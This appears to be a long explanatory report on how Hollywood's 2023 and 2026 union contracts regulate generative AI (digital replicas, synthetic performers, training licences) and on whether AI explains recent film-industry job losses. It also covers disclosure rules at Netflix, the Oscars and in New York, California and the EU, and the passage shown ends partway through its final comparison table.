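If a studio has a chatbot draft a screenplay and then hires a writer to work on it, the studio must disclose that the draft came from AI. It must also pay the writer for a new screenplay, not at the lower rate for a rewrite, and the draft can't reduce the writer's credit. The studio can't make the writer use ChatGPT, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. Disputes normally go to arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker.

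These rules remove most of what writers feared in 2023 that studios could save by using AI, but an executive can still ask a chatbot for 50 film ideas before hiring anyone. The 2026 contract kept all these rules and added one provision, on licences to train AI, which also appears in the actors' and directors' contracts. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract's summary "fairly light" on AI.

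### Copying an actor

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, the memorandum of agreement that followed the strike, sets separate rules for making a digital replica and for using it. A studio must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the scan is sooner than that. The actor has to sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. Scanning counts as work, and an actor who comes in only for a scan normally gets a day's pay. Since 2026 the studio has also needed a business reason for the scan, though it doesn't have to volunteer the reason to the actor.

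The studio generally needs a second consent to use a replica of the actor in scenes the actor never filmed, and it must give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It must then estimate, in good faith and using objective criteria, how many days the actor would have worked in person, and pay for those days. If an actor who earns $2,000 a day films for one day and a replica performs scenes that would have taken three more, the studio owes another $6,000. The extra days also count towards residuals, the payments actors receive when a film goes on to new markets.

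Some actors get no extra money. A series regular's fee may already cover the days in question, and stars on large flat fees don't qualify. The replica rules also don't cover the long-standing use of effects for stunts too dangerous for a person, or for scenes in which nobody could recognise the actor, such as when the character is masked.

SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), explains that a studio owns the replicas it makes. But the studio needs new consent, and usually has to make a new payment, to use one in another film. It can't get that consent when it first hires the actor, except for specific projects such as the later films of a trilogy. These terms are much stricter than those the union's chief negotiator accused the studios of proposing for background actors in 2023, which were one day's pay for use forever.

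The 2026 contract deals with several weaknesses in these rules. The terms below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| The studio builds a replica from the film's own footage | The definition required the actor's "physical participation", such as a scan | The replica rules apply without a scan |
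| The studio alters a scene to fit a later script | "Scripted" could mean a script the actor never saw | Only a script the actor had by the last day of filming that scene counts |
| The studio uses a replica that somebody else made | Consent, but no minimum fee | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| A replica speaks the actor's lines in another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
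| The actors go on strike | The studio could rely on consent it already had | No use that requires consent if the actor could refuse to work |
| The studio sells a replica | The buyer needs consent for new uses | The seller also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules in writing |

The change on scans matters most for the tools in the recent deals, because a model fine-tuned on dailies doesn't need anyone to be scanned. Under the 2023 wording, a studio could have argued that the model's outputs weren't replicas.

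An actor who suspects a breach has to go to arbitration, and the 2023 contract allows the arbitrator to award only money. The arbitrator couldn't order a studio to cut a scene that used a replica without the actor's consent.

### Relighting a face

Suppose a cloud darkened an actor's best take, and the editor uses AI to brighten her face. This alters existing footage of her performance, so the studio needs her consent only if the footage is no longer "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2023 contract also exempts changes for purposes such as cosmetics, continuity, clarity and visual effects. Relighting falls within that list, so the studio doesn't have to notify her, ask her or pay her for the change.

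The rules are less clear if software redraws an actress's face so that she looks less angry. She could object that this isn't what she performed, and the studio could reply that the script never called for anger. The contract joins script and performance with "and/or", which could support either argument. The 2026 contract settles which script counts, but not whether the script takes precedence over the performance. The film-makers who once added a tear to Keanu Reeves's face might have been within these rules if the script had him crying.

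InterPositive's missing reaction shot raises the same difficulty. If a model generates three seconds of the younger sister listening to the confession, the actor never filmed that footage, so the new rule on replicas made without a scan should apply. But if the script already had her listening, the studio can argue that the scene remains as scripted, so it doesn't need her consent. It probably wouldn't owe her extra pay either, because the contract requires no payment for a replica in a scene that the actor also performed in person. The contract's example is an actor who is filmed in the front seat of a car and digitally moved to the back.

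### Filling a stadium

SAG-AFTRA's contract covers background actors only up to a certain number, called the coverage maximum, and a producer can hire any others on non-union terms. A producer can't use digital replicas to avoid hiring the covered actors. If a film needed a stadium crowd of 60,000 and the maximum were 85, the producer would have to hire 85 people before creating the other 59,915 by computer.

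The rules for those seats depend on the method:

- The crew can film the 85 extras in one block of seats, move them to the next and join the pictures. The contract calls this "tiling" and excludes it from the replica rules, so the extras have no right to refuse it under those rules.
- The producer can scan the extras and scatter copies of them around the stands. Each extra is entitled to notice, consent and pay for the scanning time, but not to a fee for every copy. If a copy takes a principal role, the extra gets at least an actor's minimum pay for the days the role would have taken.
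- A model can generate spectators who look like nobody in particular. The replica rules don't apply, because the producer hasn't copied anyone.

The third method could still fall under the rules for synthetic performers, which protect human roles that the contract would otherwise have covered. The producer would answer that nobody was going to hire 60,000 extras, and that a face a few pixels high hardly gives the impression of a real performer. That argument is strong for faces in row 90 but much weaker for the first 85 places. The clause that protects those places mentions only "digital replication", so the union would probably have to rely on the synthetic-performer rules there too.

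A producer may have fewer obligations when generating a crowd with AI than when digitally copying real extras. The contract gives extras some control over the use of their faces and guarantees them a few jobs, but it doesn't require producers to fill crowd scenes with real people.

### Casting a synthetic performer

The best-known dispute over synthetic performers concerns Tilly Norwood, an AI-made "actress". Norwood's creator, Eline Van der Velden, said in September 2025 that talent agents were interested. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was not an actor, and objected that the software was trained on performers' work without permission or payment.

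The 2023 contract required a producer to notify the union before replacing a human actor with a synthetic performer, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that bargaining could end with no payment. The 2026 contract keeps this duty and sets a strict schedule for it. It also adds "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and a statement that producers do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

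If the producer of the pier film wants an AI-made lighthouse keeper, the producer first has to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. If the union objects, the producer has to show what the synthetic keeper adds beyond what a digital replica of a real actor could do. The union can take a breach to arbitration and seek more than the wages an actor would have earned. This change is important because a producer who broke the rule would otherwise pay no more than one who hired an actor.

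TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* interpreted the "significant additional value" test to mean that producers would have to prove the value of a character like Norwood, but the published summary doesn't define the phrase. A producer might argue that a synthetic character adds value because it saves money that can be spent elsewhere in the film, such as on a better storm scene. The union would reply that saving money doesn't itself add value to the film. An arbitrator may have to decide, and the union has no veto in the meantime.

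A producer could also avoid the definition by generating the keeper's face and hiring an actor to speak the lines, because a character counts as synthetic only if no natural person voices it. This would employ a voice actor but eliminate the on-screen role. The comparison with replicas also means that a computer-made copy can count as "human performance" under the test.

Real actors have some protection against producers copying their features. If a producer's prompt names an actor and asks for that actor's nose, and the nose is recognisable in the result, the producer must negotiate with the actor and get their consent. The rule applies only if the prompt names the actor, so a producer may be able to avoid it by carefully describing the same nose.

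SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements sets the fee for a synthetic performer at one and a half times what an actor earns for a session, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The film contract sets no fee, and it does not apply to every production that carries a Hollywood studio's name. It presumably does not cover *Eklavya*, the Indian series in which Lionsgate Play has cast an AI-made lead.

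### Training on dailies and old films

If Netflix fine-tunes an InterPositive model on a film's dailies, the training clips will include its actors' faces. SAG-AFTRA's contract gives the actors no right to refuse the training or be paid for it. In 2023 the studios agreed only to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage used to train systems that create synthetic performers.

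The 2026 contracts give all three unions a right to be told about some licences for AI training. Under the memorandum published by WGA (2026), a studio must notify the writers' guild in writing when it licenses writers' work to an unaffiliated company, receives compensation, and allows the company to train a commercially available, public-facing system that creates new material. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The actors' clause is very similar. Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* reported that directors would also be notified when a studio licensed their work for training.

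An arrangement has to meet all of the conditions, and most of the arrangements studios have announced so far would fail at least one.

| Arrangement, if a studio made it now | Notice to the actors' and writers' unions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix trains an InterPositive model on dailies | No | Netflix owns InterPositive |
| Lionsgate gives Runway its library for a custom model | Probably not | The model is for the studio, not the public |
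| Adobe trains models on Disney's characters | Probably not | Disney's own staff use the models |
| Google pays to train its general models on a studio's films | Yes | An outside company pays, and the public can use the result |

The clause doesn't require the studio to share the fee, even where it applies. The duty arises when a studio "grants" a licence, so the union may first hear of a deal after the two companies have signed it. Separately, writers have kept the ability since 2023 to challenge the use of their existing work to train AI. DLA Piper (2023) listed this among the main terms of that year's contract. The 2026 contract also preserves the guild's right under labour law to ask studios for information.

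The sisters can control some of the model's output. The replica rules would apply if Netflix used the model to put one of them in a new scene, but not if it used the model to redraw the pier. Using a replica in a sequel would require fresh consent. The contract doesn't settle whether the fine-tuned model is itself a replica. One could argue that it isn't, because it is only a collection of numbers, or that it is, because it can produce the younger sister's face on request. If it is a replica, Netflix must restrict access to it and protect it from copying.

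### The director's part

The Directors Guild has the broadest protection against studios handing a job to software. TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle* (2026) said the guild's contract was the first in Hollywood to state that studios can't delegate members' work to generative AI. The guild won that language in 2023 and renewed it in 2026.

The new contract extends directors' existing creative rights to AI-generated footage. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums this up as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. A studio must consult the director before it uses generative AI in the creative elements of a film. Directors who complete all the scheduled filming are entitled, if available, to direct additional scenes and retakes. These rules suggest that the director of the pier film should direct the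 missing reaction shot even if no camera is used.

This rule gives directors a right to be consulted but doesn't require their consent, so it doesn't stop a studio from using a generated shot that the director objects to. Only the director has this right, so it doesn't help an actor who dislikes a change that the director wants. The contract assumes that directors will use AI tools, and the studios will also pay for a programme to improve members' AI skills.

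### What each side says it won

SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called the actors' contract "a very strong deal that builds on the gains of 2023" in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). Christopher Nolan, president of the DGA, had named three main aims, including security for members as AI changes the industry. "We succeeded in these areas," he said in a DGA statement (2026). The writers' union devotes far more of its summary to its health fund than to AI.

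The studios mostly present the contracts as bringing labor stability. AMPTP (2026) cited "substantial gains for guild members" and "greater stability across the entertainment business", and praised the "strong job protections" in the directors' deal. The studios gained four years without another round of bargaining with these unions, a year longer than usual, and kept the freedom to train models in-house.

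Both accounts can be accurate, because the unions gained the most on replicas and the least on training. But AI video can change a lot during a four-year contract. One signed in the spring of 2022 would have predated ChatGPT and still been in force in the spring of 2026. Writers and studios have agreed to meet twice a year about AI, which may help, but the meetings don't oblige a studio to change anything.

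### Crew, animation and effects workers

IATSE negotiated its current contract in 2024, before most of the deals between studios and AI companies. The contract lets an employer require crew members to use AI tools, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces another covered worker. This protects an art director from having to write prompts that eliminate a colleague's job, but it does much less for a carpenter who isn't hired because AI added the carvings to a cardboard column, as it did on *Moses*.

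The Animation Guild's 2024 contract lets studios require artists to use generative AI. The studio has to notify them, and an artist can ask to discuss alternatives, but the studio makes the final decision. Some members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the deal because they thought its AI terms were too weak. Actors who voice television cartoons have a separate SAG-AFTRA contract. The version members ratified in March 2024 ran until 30 June 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA (2024).

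Most visual effects artists in the United States have no union contract. Studios usually send effects work to outside companies, whose compositors, rotoscope artists and effects animators are mostly not unionised. In-house effects crews at Marvel and Walt Disney Pictures voted to join IATSE in 2023, but they are a small part of the workforce. Without a union contract, an effects company can generally use software for a compositor's relighting work without notifying or consulting a union.

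## Effects on jobs

Film and television employment in Los Angeles has fallen by more than a third since 2022. Most of the fall came before studios were using much AI in finished shots, and it has better-documented causes than AI, although AI is blamed in some headlines. Visual effects artists still have good reason to worry about the next few years, because they do much of the work that AI handles best. Even if studios spent the savings from AI on making more programmes, this would probably not replace all the work these artists stand to lose.

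### What managers said in 2023

The best-known survey of AI and entertainment jobs is now three years old. The consultancy CVL Economics conducted it for *Future Unscripted* (2024), a study commissioned by the Animation Guild and three artists' organisations. The firm surveyed 300 American executives and managers between 17 November and 22 December 2023, starting about a week after the actors' strike ended. Of these, 120 worked in film, television and animation, and the rest worked in broadcasting, games, music, publishing and online media.

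Three-quarters of the respondents said generative AI had "supported the elimination, reduction, or consolidation of jobs" in their division. This wording is so broad that a manager who merged two posts counts the same as one who dismissed 50 people, and AI can "support" a cut without being the main reason for it. The figure also covers all six industries, not film alone.

The survey's figures on adoption make the result harder to interpret. Only 25% of respondents said their company had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or in the early stages. So at least half of all respondents linked AI to job cuts or mergers at companies with no established programme. Staff may have been using ChatGPT informally, or managers may have cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do.

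CVL Economics forecast that AI would "disrupt" 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or 21.4% of the total. It combined employment data with managers' estimates of the share of jobs that AI would merge or replace within three years. The figure does not subtract new jobs, although 94% of the managers surveyed expected AI to create new roles. CVL warned that a disrupted job was not necessarily a lost one. This makes the forecast almost impossible to check, because an artist whose job has changed still appears in the payroll records.

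About a third of the film and television managers surveyed expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, and about a quarter named compositors. Only 15% named storyboard artists, although storyboarding was one of the first uses of AI in the deals at both Lionsgate and A24.

### How far employment has fallen

Los Angeles County's film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from its 2022 peak, according to a county analysis published in November and reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reports that film, television and sound jobs across California have fallen 29.6% since late 2022.

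Filming on location has dropped further. FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates filming permits, counted 36,792 shoot days in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). A shoot day is roughly one crew filming on location for one day. The decline has since slowed. MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) gives 4,171 shoot days for July to September 2026, down from 4,380 a year earlier.

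| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television payroll jobs, Los Angeles County | 2022 peak to 2025 | −36.3% | Hall |
| Film, television and sound jobs, California | Late 2022 to 2025 | −29.6% | Otis College |
| Hours worked behind the camera | Since 2022 | −36% | The Washington Times |
| Location shoot days, Los Angeles | 2022 to 2025 | −46.5% | The Washington Times |
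| Location shoot days, Los Angeles | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | −4.8% | MyNewsLA |
| Streaming series made in the United States | 2022 to 2025 | −23.2% | Hall |

Measuring from 2022, the peak of a boom, makes the losses look larger. The county had nearly 53,000 fewer payroll jobs than in 2022, but about 25,000 fewer than in 2019. The drop from 2019 is still serious, at 21.3%.

Shoot days are also a poor measure of AI's effect. They exclude post-production and filming on soundstages, such as the week Jon Erwin spent on *Moses*. Payroll figures miss freelancers, who do a large share of creative work.

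None of these figures show why jobs were lost. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* nevertheless reported that Los Angeles County's film and sound industry had lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026 "as AI reshapes production". The losses coincided with the spread of AI, but also with several other developments that may have contributed.

### Other reasons for the fall

The simplest explanation for the job losses is that streaming companies ordered too many series and then cut back. The number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025, according to the county analysis. Otis College attributes the decline to competition for subscribers whose payments did not cover the cost of the programmes. Fewer series means less work for compositors, regardless of the software they use.

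The 2023 strikes then stopped much of the remaining work for months, which explains much of that year's drop in jobs. Otis College's annual update on California's creative industries (2026) found that Los Angeles County lost another 10% of its film, television and sound jobs in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The strikes can't directly explain these later losses.

Productions have also moved away. The number of cinema films made in the county fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and more than three-quarters of that decline was due to lost market share, according to the county analysis. The county's share of streaming series dropped from 34.6% to 23.6%. If these are shares of the number of series, the county made about 98 in 2025 and would have made about 143 at its old share. TheWrap's *Paramount-WB Deal Could Cost LA 4,500 Film and TV Jobs* reports that, of the 73 films with known locations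 on their 2025 slates, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery shot only four in California.

Where shows are filmed depends heavily on money. After California recently opened its tax credits to more television projects, comedy shoot days in Los Angeles rose from 79 to 192 in a year, and the drama *Tracker* moved there from British Columbia. No one has measured an effect of AI on filming close to this size.

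But work moving elsewhere can't explain everything, because other production centres are struggling too. Luminate (2026), an entertainment data company, described Hollywood's "new normal" as smaller and more spread out. Fuster (2026) also noted in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending had fallen internationally.

The causes of the decline also vary by type of production. In *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*, Fuster (2026) attributes a 12.7% fall in shoot days in the second quarter of 2026 to reality television leaving Los Angeles. Commercial production fell 15.9% in the third quarter. AI could plausibly have contributed to that fall, since AFP thought AI-made advertisements had already crossed a quality threshold. But commercials also don't qualify for California's tax credits, and advertisers have been moving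 from television to cheaper online formats for years.

Mergers mainly threaten future jobs. MyNewsLA's *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) reports the county's estimate that 4,500 jobs are at risk over three years. Hall cites a lower figure for Greater Los Angeles, about 2,495, mostly in corporate, technology and similar departments. If those jobs disappear while the merged company is also adopting AI, it will be even harder to tell what caused the losses.

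### The collapse of Technicolor

Visual effects companies were in trouble before AI could do much of their work. Technicolor, whose effects studio MPC worked on *Mufasa: The Lion King*, collapsed in early 2025, and the British company Jellyfish also failed that year. Adrian Pennington, writing for the trade publication IBC, found it hard not to connect Technicolor's closure with the advance of AI, but also described the industry's margins as "wafer-thin".

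The timing of Technicolor's collapse is evidence against AI as the main cause. The company failed months before Netflix disclosed its first use of AI-generated footage in the finished version of an original. TheWrap's *The End of Technicolor and Jellyfish* traced the visual effects industry's troubles to at least 2013, when Rhythm & Hues won an Oscar for *Life of Pi* while in serious financial difficulty. Expectations about AI may have made investors less willing to rescue Technicolor, but that is different from software taking over its work.

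A shortage of commissions is a more likely cause of job losses in Britain, where Jon Creamer of the trade magazine *Televisual* described 2024 as a year of little work, closures and struggling freelancers. The surviving companies sounded more hopeful by the end of 2025, but that doesn't show that jobs have returned, since companies could recover while employing fewer artists.

### How to isolate AI's effect

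Otis College made the most serious attempt to separate AI from the other causes. It looked at nine creative sectors in California, including fashion and software-based media as well as film. Together they lost about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025. Otis College first divided the loss using a method called shift-share analysis:

change in jobs = Jg + J(i − g) + J(r − i)

- J is the number of jobs at the start.
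- g is the growth rate of all employment in the country.
- i is the national growth rate of the industry.
- r is the industry's growth rate in California.

Suppose California starts with 150,000 film jobs. National employment then grows by 4%, while film employment falls by 15% nationally and by 30% in California, a loss of 45,000 jobs in the state. Growth at the national rate would have added 6,000 jobs, but the film industry's decline relative to overall employment removed 28,500, and conditions particular to California removed another 22,500.

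California-specific conditions accounted for about 57,000 of the 114,000 lost jobs. But shift-share analysis can't rule out AI as a cause, because if every studio in the country adopted the same tool, the resulting job losses would count as part of the industry's poor performance.

In a second test, Otis College used three existing measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. It found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than the rest of California's economy, and that highly exposed creative sectors had done no worse in California than elsewhere. The college concluded that AI was not responsible for the state's creative job losses.

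This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the losses up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about visual effects. One of the three measures estimates how many tasks a language model could automate, which works better for writers and programmers than for compositors. Another dates from 2021, before usable video models existed. The data also end before the large deals of 2026. Otis College wrote that Netflix was using AI mainly for advertising and merchandising, but by July Netflix had reported using generative AI in about 300 titles.

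Funding could bias the research in either direction. Sony Pictures supports Otis College's annual study, and a union helped commission CVL's survey. These ties don't prove bias, and Otis College's payroll data come from government records.

A better test would compare workers on the same productions. Strikes and commissioning slumps reduce work for both lighting electricians and rotoscope artists, but AI should affect the rotoscope artists much more. If electricians kept 60% of their hours and rotoscope artists kept 30%, rotoscoping work would have halved relative to lighting work, and this relative fall would be a first estimate of AI's effect.

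Even this comparison would have to count workers in India, where studios already send much of their rotoscoping. AI sets may also reduce the electricians' hours, which would hide part of the effect. Netflix could avoid some of these problems by introducing InterPositive's tool to productions in a random order and recording the hours in every department. No studio has published a study like this.

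### What workers fear

Ben Affleck said at a CNBC conference in November 2024 that he "wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business" and that AI was "going to hammer that space, and it already is" (Berger, 2024, *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’*). He had already founded InterPositive, so he had inside knowledge but also an interest in making the technology sound powerful.

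Matt Damon doubted that studios would keep paying for shoots like *The Odyssey*. A shoot across three continents employs drivers, caterers, carpenters and local extras. If a studio generates the islands with AI instead of filming on location, it needs few of these workers, even if every actor and camera operator keeps their job. But Damon's prediction was about budgets, which could also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

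Effects workers describe a slower change. Otis College interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, visual effects, animation and related fields in late 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees found AI most reliable for tasks with a clear right answer, such as rotoscoping, removing wires and logging footage. The owner of one effects company said a television production had 15 artists "fixing the AI", and that the cost cancelled out the savings.

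Otis College concluded from the interviews that AI was replacing tasks, not workers. But it also quoted a video editor who said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and added that employers had recommended AI tools instead. A studio can eliminate a job this way without dismissing anyone, by not hiring the next assistant. Another editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable, which suggests that employers and researchers may underestimate how much people use it.

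*The Limits of Disruption* (2026), a study based on 12 interviews with visual effects practitioners and 26 news articles from the first half of 2025, found that public debate often overstated the replacement of workers. The practitioners valued AI mainly for developing ideas and making quick visualisations. The technology has improved considerably since those articles appeared. *AI in VFX* (August 2026), an analysis by the consultancy Roland Berger, still predicted that artistry would survive, but found that AI was reducing the labour needed for structured, repeatable work. These findings are much more reassuring for supervisors than for workers who do repetitive tasks such as tracing actors' hair.

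### Would more programmes make up for it?

Ted Sarandos has said that the savings from AI "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", Gerut reported. Affleck argued similarly in 2024 that studios should respond to lower costs by making more shows.

Robert Zemeckis's film *Here* is one plausible example of AI creating work. The film follows characters played by Tom Hanks and Robin Wright over several decades, and an AI tool made the actors look younger. Jim Geduldick, its virtual production supervisor, told The Hollywood Reporter, in *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, that conventional effects would have cost too much for the film to get made. If he is right, every job on the $45 million production depended on AI, including the jobs of people who never used the software.

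The argument is much less convincing for effects workers as a group. Suppose a studio makes 100 productions a year and AI reduces the cost of each by 20%. The studio can then make 125 productions for the same total spending (100 ÷ 0.8). But if each production needs half as much effects work as before, all 125 together need only as much as 62.5 did previously. Total effects work falls by 37.5%, even though the studio has reinvested all its savings.

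The same calculation works for any occupation:

W = (1 − e)(1 + s) ÷ (1 − c)

- W is the occupation's total work, as a share of what it was before.
- e is the cut in its work on each production.
- s is the growth in the studio's total spending.
- c is the cut in the cost of each production.

If spending stays the same, an occupation gains work only if e is smaller than c. In this example, that means AI reduces the occupation's work on each production by less than 20%. The cuts in the table are illustrative, except the last, which uses the cost forecast for extras in Affleck's patent application.

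| Occupation | Cut in work per production | Change in total work |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 0% | +25% |
| Editors | 10% | +12.5% |
| Set designers | 20% | 0% |
| Visual effects artists | 50% | −37.5% |
| Background actors | 70% | −62.5% |

To restore the lost effects work, the studio would have to make 200 productions instead of 125, which would require 60% more spending even at the lower cost. Gerut reported that Netflix expected its content spending to rise by 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the previous five years. Spending would take about five years to grow by 60% at 10% a year, and about six years at 8%. Inflation and further improvements in AI would make this take longer.

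Spending would probably have grown without AI too. If it rose by 60% and AI changed nothing, effects artists would have 60% more work than at the start. With AI, they would have only the same amount as at the start, so AI can reduce their work even when the total does not fall.

Directors could also ask for more effects. If AI halves the labour on each shot, 125 productions would each need 60% more shots to employ the same number of people. This is quite possible for a series that previously couldn't afford a battle scene. But the extra shots would cost money, reducing the 20% saving and the number of extra productions.

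The example also favors Sarandos's argument because halving the effects bill reduces a production's cost by 20% only if effects were 40% of the budget. If they were 20%, the saving would be 10%, the studio could make only 11% more productions, and total effects work would fall by 44%. AI could make up the rest of the 20% saving by reducing spending on sets and extras, but then those workers would lose out too.

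Sarandos did not promise to spend all the savings, or to spend them on the same workers. Netflix bought back $4.7 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026. If it reinvested only half the savings in the original example, it could make 12.5% more productions, but effects work would still fall by nearly 44%. The extra programmes could also be live boxing matches or dramas made in Argentina, which would provide little work for compositors in Los Angeles.

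### Who might gain

Workers are most likely to benefit if AI barely reduces the work they do on each production. Each extra drama still needs a director, a writer and leading actors, though they gain only if viewers have time to watch more dramas. Otis College estimated in its annual update that the number of creative professionals in California rose by 2.1% in 2025 while support jobs shrank. That fits the pattern, but the figure is partly a statistical forecast and includes designers outside the entertainment industry.

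Cheaper films may also bring some work back to Los Angeles. The county has gained market share only in films with budgets under $20 million, rising from 8.3% in 2019–2021 to 12.3% in 2022–2025. The county analysis does not attribute this gain to AI. If AI makes more small films affordable, though, local crews would be well placed to work on them.

New occupations are appearing, mostly in small numbers. *Young Washington* had five AI artists and an AI producer, and Lionsgate has a chief AI officer. Studios will also need people to label footage, check generated shots for errors and keep records of performers' consent. Some of this work will create new jobs, and some will go to existing staff. In CVL's survey, about half of the companies that had started to adopt AI said it had created new tasks, and about half said employees had needed training.

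Geduldick accepted that a production might no longer need a 300-person effects team, but said it would still need "a dedicated set of artists to wield the AI". He did not say how many. *Young Washington* had six AI specialists, and it would take 50 films with that many to employ 300 people. The comparison is rough, because *Young Washington* also used conventional effects and was much smaller than the productions that need such a large team.

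Experienced compositors are probably well placed for the new jobs, since they can see when the light on a face is wrong. Beginners are in a worse position because many start with the repetitive tasks that AI does best. CVL warned in 2024 that losing those posts would leave fewer people qualified for senior ones 10 or 20 years later. Otis College found that this was not yet happening on a large scale.

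## Disclosure, awards and public reaction

Studios have no general duty under American law to tell audiences when a film uses AI. Artists who worked on the film usually know which shots used it, but viewers can't look this up. Union contracts require studios to notify performers of some uses, and producers who work for Netflix must tell the company when they use AI. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, can ask about AI use in films that compete for one.

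### What producers must tell Netflix

Netflix issued its rules for production partners in August 2025, as Parisi (2025), in *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, reported. Sarandos had disclosed the AI-made building collapse in *El Eternauta* a month earlier. The rules cover outside effects companies as well as producers, and all of them should tell their Netflix contact about any generative AI they plan to use. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reproduces five conditions under which telling Netflix may be enough:

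- The output doesn't copy recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's material.
- The work takes place on a secure business system where possible.
- The output is temporary and won't be in the finished programme.
- AI doesn't replace or create performances or union work without consent.

A producer who can't confirm that all five conditions are met has to ask Netflix, which may require written approval. Written approval is always required if the output will appear in the finished programme or involves an actor's likeness, personal data or somebody else's intellectual property. Netflix's examples of uses that need approval include generating a second killer doll for *Squid Game*, altering an actor's lips to fit new dialogue, and asking for a character with Meryl Streep's nose.

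Netflix requires little oversight of AI-generated mood boards and concept sketches, according to the trade site Cartoon Brew. An artist can use AI to try out styles for a city backdrop, but if the backdrop appears in the final shot, Netflix has to review it and will probably want a person to rework it. Netflix is less strict about a document glimpsed in the background than about a letter that a character reads aloud.

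The condition on training in Netflix's guidance seems to rule out InterPositive's use of dailies. Netflix wrote the guidance before it bought InterPositive, probably to stop outside suppliers from keeping its footage, and it can approve its own tool. The guidance also says that a model trained to alter a performer can be used only for the production in question, which fits InterPositive's practice.

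All this information goes to Netflix, not to subscribers. RedShark News' *Netflix Lays Down the GenAI Law* asked whether the company would mention approved uses in the credits or just keep a record in case someone challenged it. Netflix's July letter to shareholders named only three of the roughly 300 titles that had used generative AI.

In January 2023, Netflix's Japanese branch announced that the animated short *Dog and Boy* had AI-generated backgrounds. The credits listed the background designer as "AI (+ Human)". Netflix said it used AI because of a labour shortage in the anime industry, and artists replied angrily that low pay had caused the shortage.

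### What audiences have a right to know

New York has come closest to requiring a label for AI performers. A law signed in December 2025 and due to take effect the following June requires advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer if they know an advertisement contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law exempts advertisements for films and series that use the performer in the same way as the work itself, so a trailer could show an AI-made character without a label if the film uses the character in the same way. The law also doesn't cover generated scenery.

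California's AI Transparency Act requires large suppliers of AI tools to put hidden data in generated pictures, video and sound, recording which system made them and when. They must also offer the public a free way to check whether their systems made a piece of content. The legislature delayed the start to August 2026 and exempted services that offer only films, television or games not made by their users. The hidden data might help an investigator who has the original clip, but a viewer watching the finished film would not see it.

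The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its disclosure rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, cover "deep fakes", including generated places that resemble real ones and could pass as authentic. The duty is lighter for fictional works, where disclosure must not spoil the viewer's enjoyment, so a line in the credits might be enough. A studio releasing a film in Europe might need that line for a generated pier that looked like a real one, but probably not for an invented planet.

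### The Oscar rules

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules on 1 May 2026 for films released that year. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) requires an acting nominee's role to be in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and what people contributed.

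The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, whose Instagram account posted "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" in March, according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). The rule would presumably also exclude a performance generated after an actor's death. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) mentions one possible case, *As Deep as the Grave*, for which film-makers recreated a younger Val Kilmer. Kilmer's family could consent on his behalf, but he would not have performed the role.

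Outside acting and writing, the Academy's rules on AI are much looser. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, stress that the Academy has not banned AI and leaves voters to judge whether people drove the creative work. Under the wording quoted by the news site The Slop, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". This is hard to reconcile with the next instruction, to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", because a voter who follows it may well mark down a heavily AI-generated film.

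The table applies both sets of rules to the pier film, assuming that real actors play the sisters and Netflix pays for it.

| Use of AI | Netflix | Oscars |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboards | The producer tells Netflix, and approval is probably unnecessary | Little or no effect |
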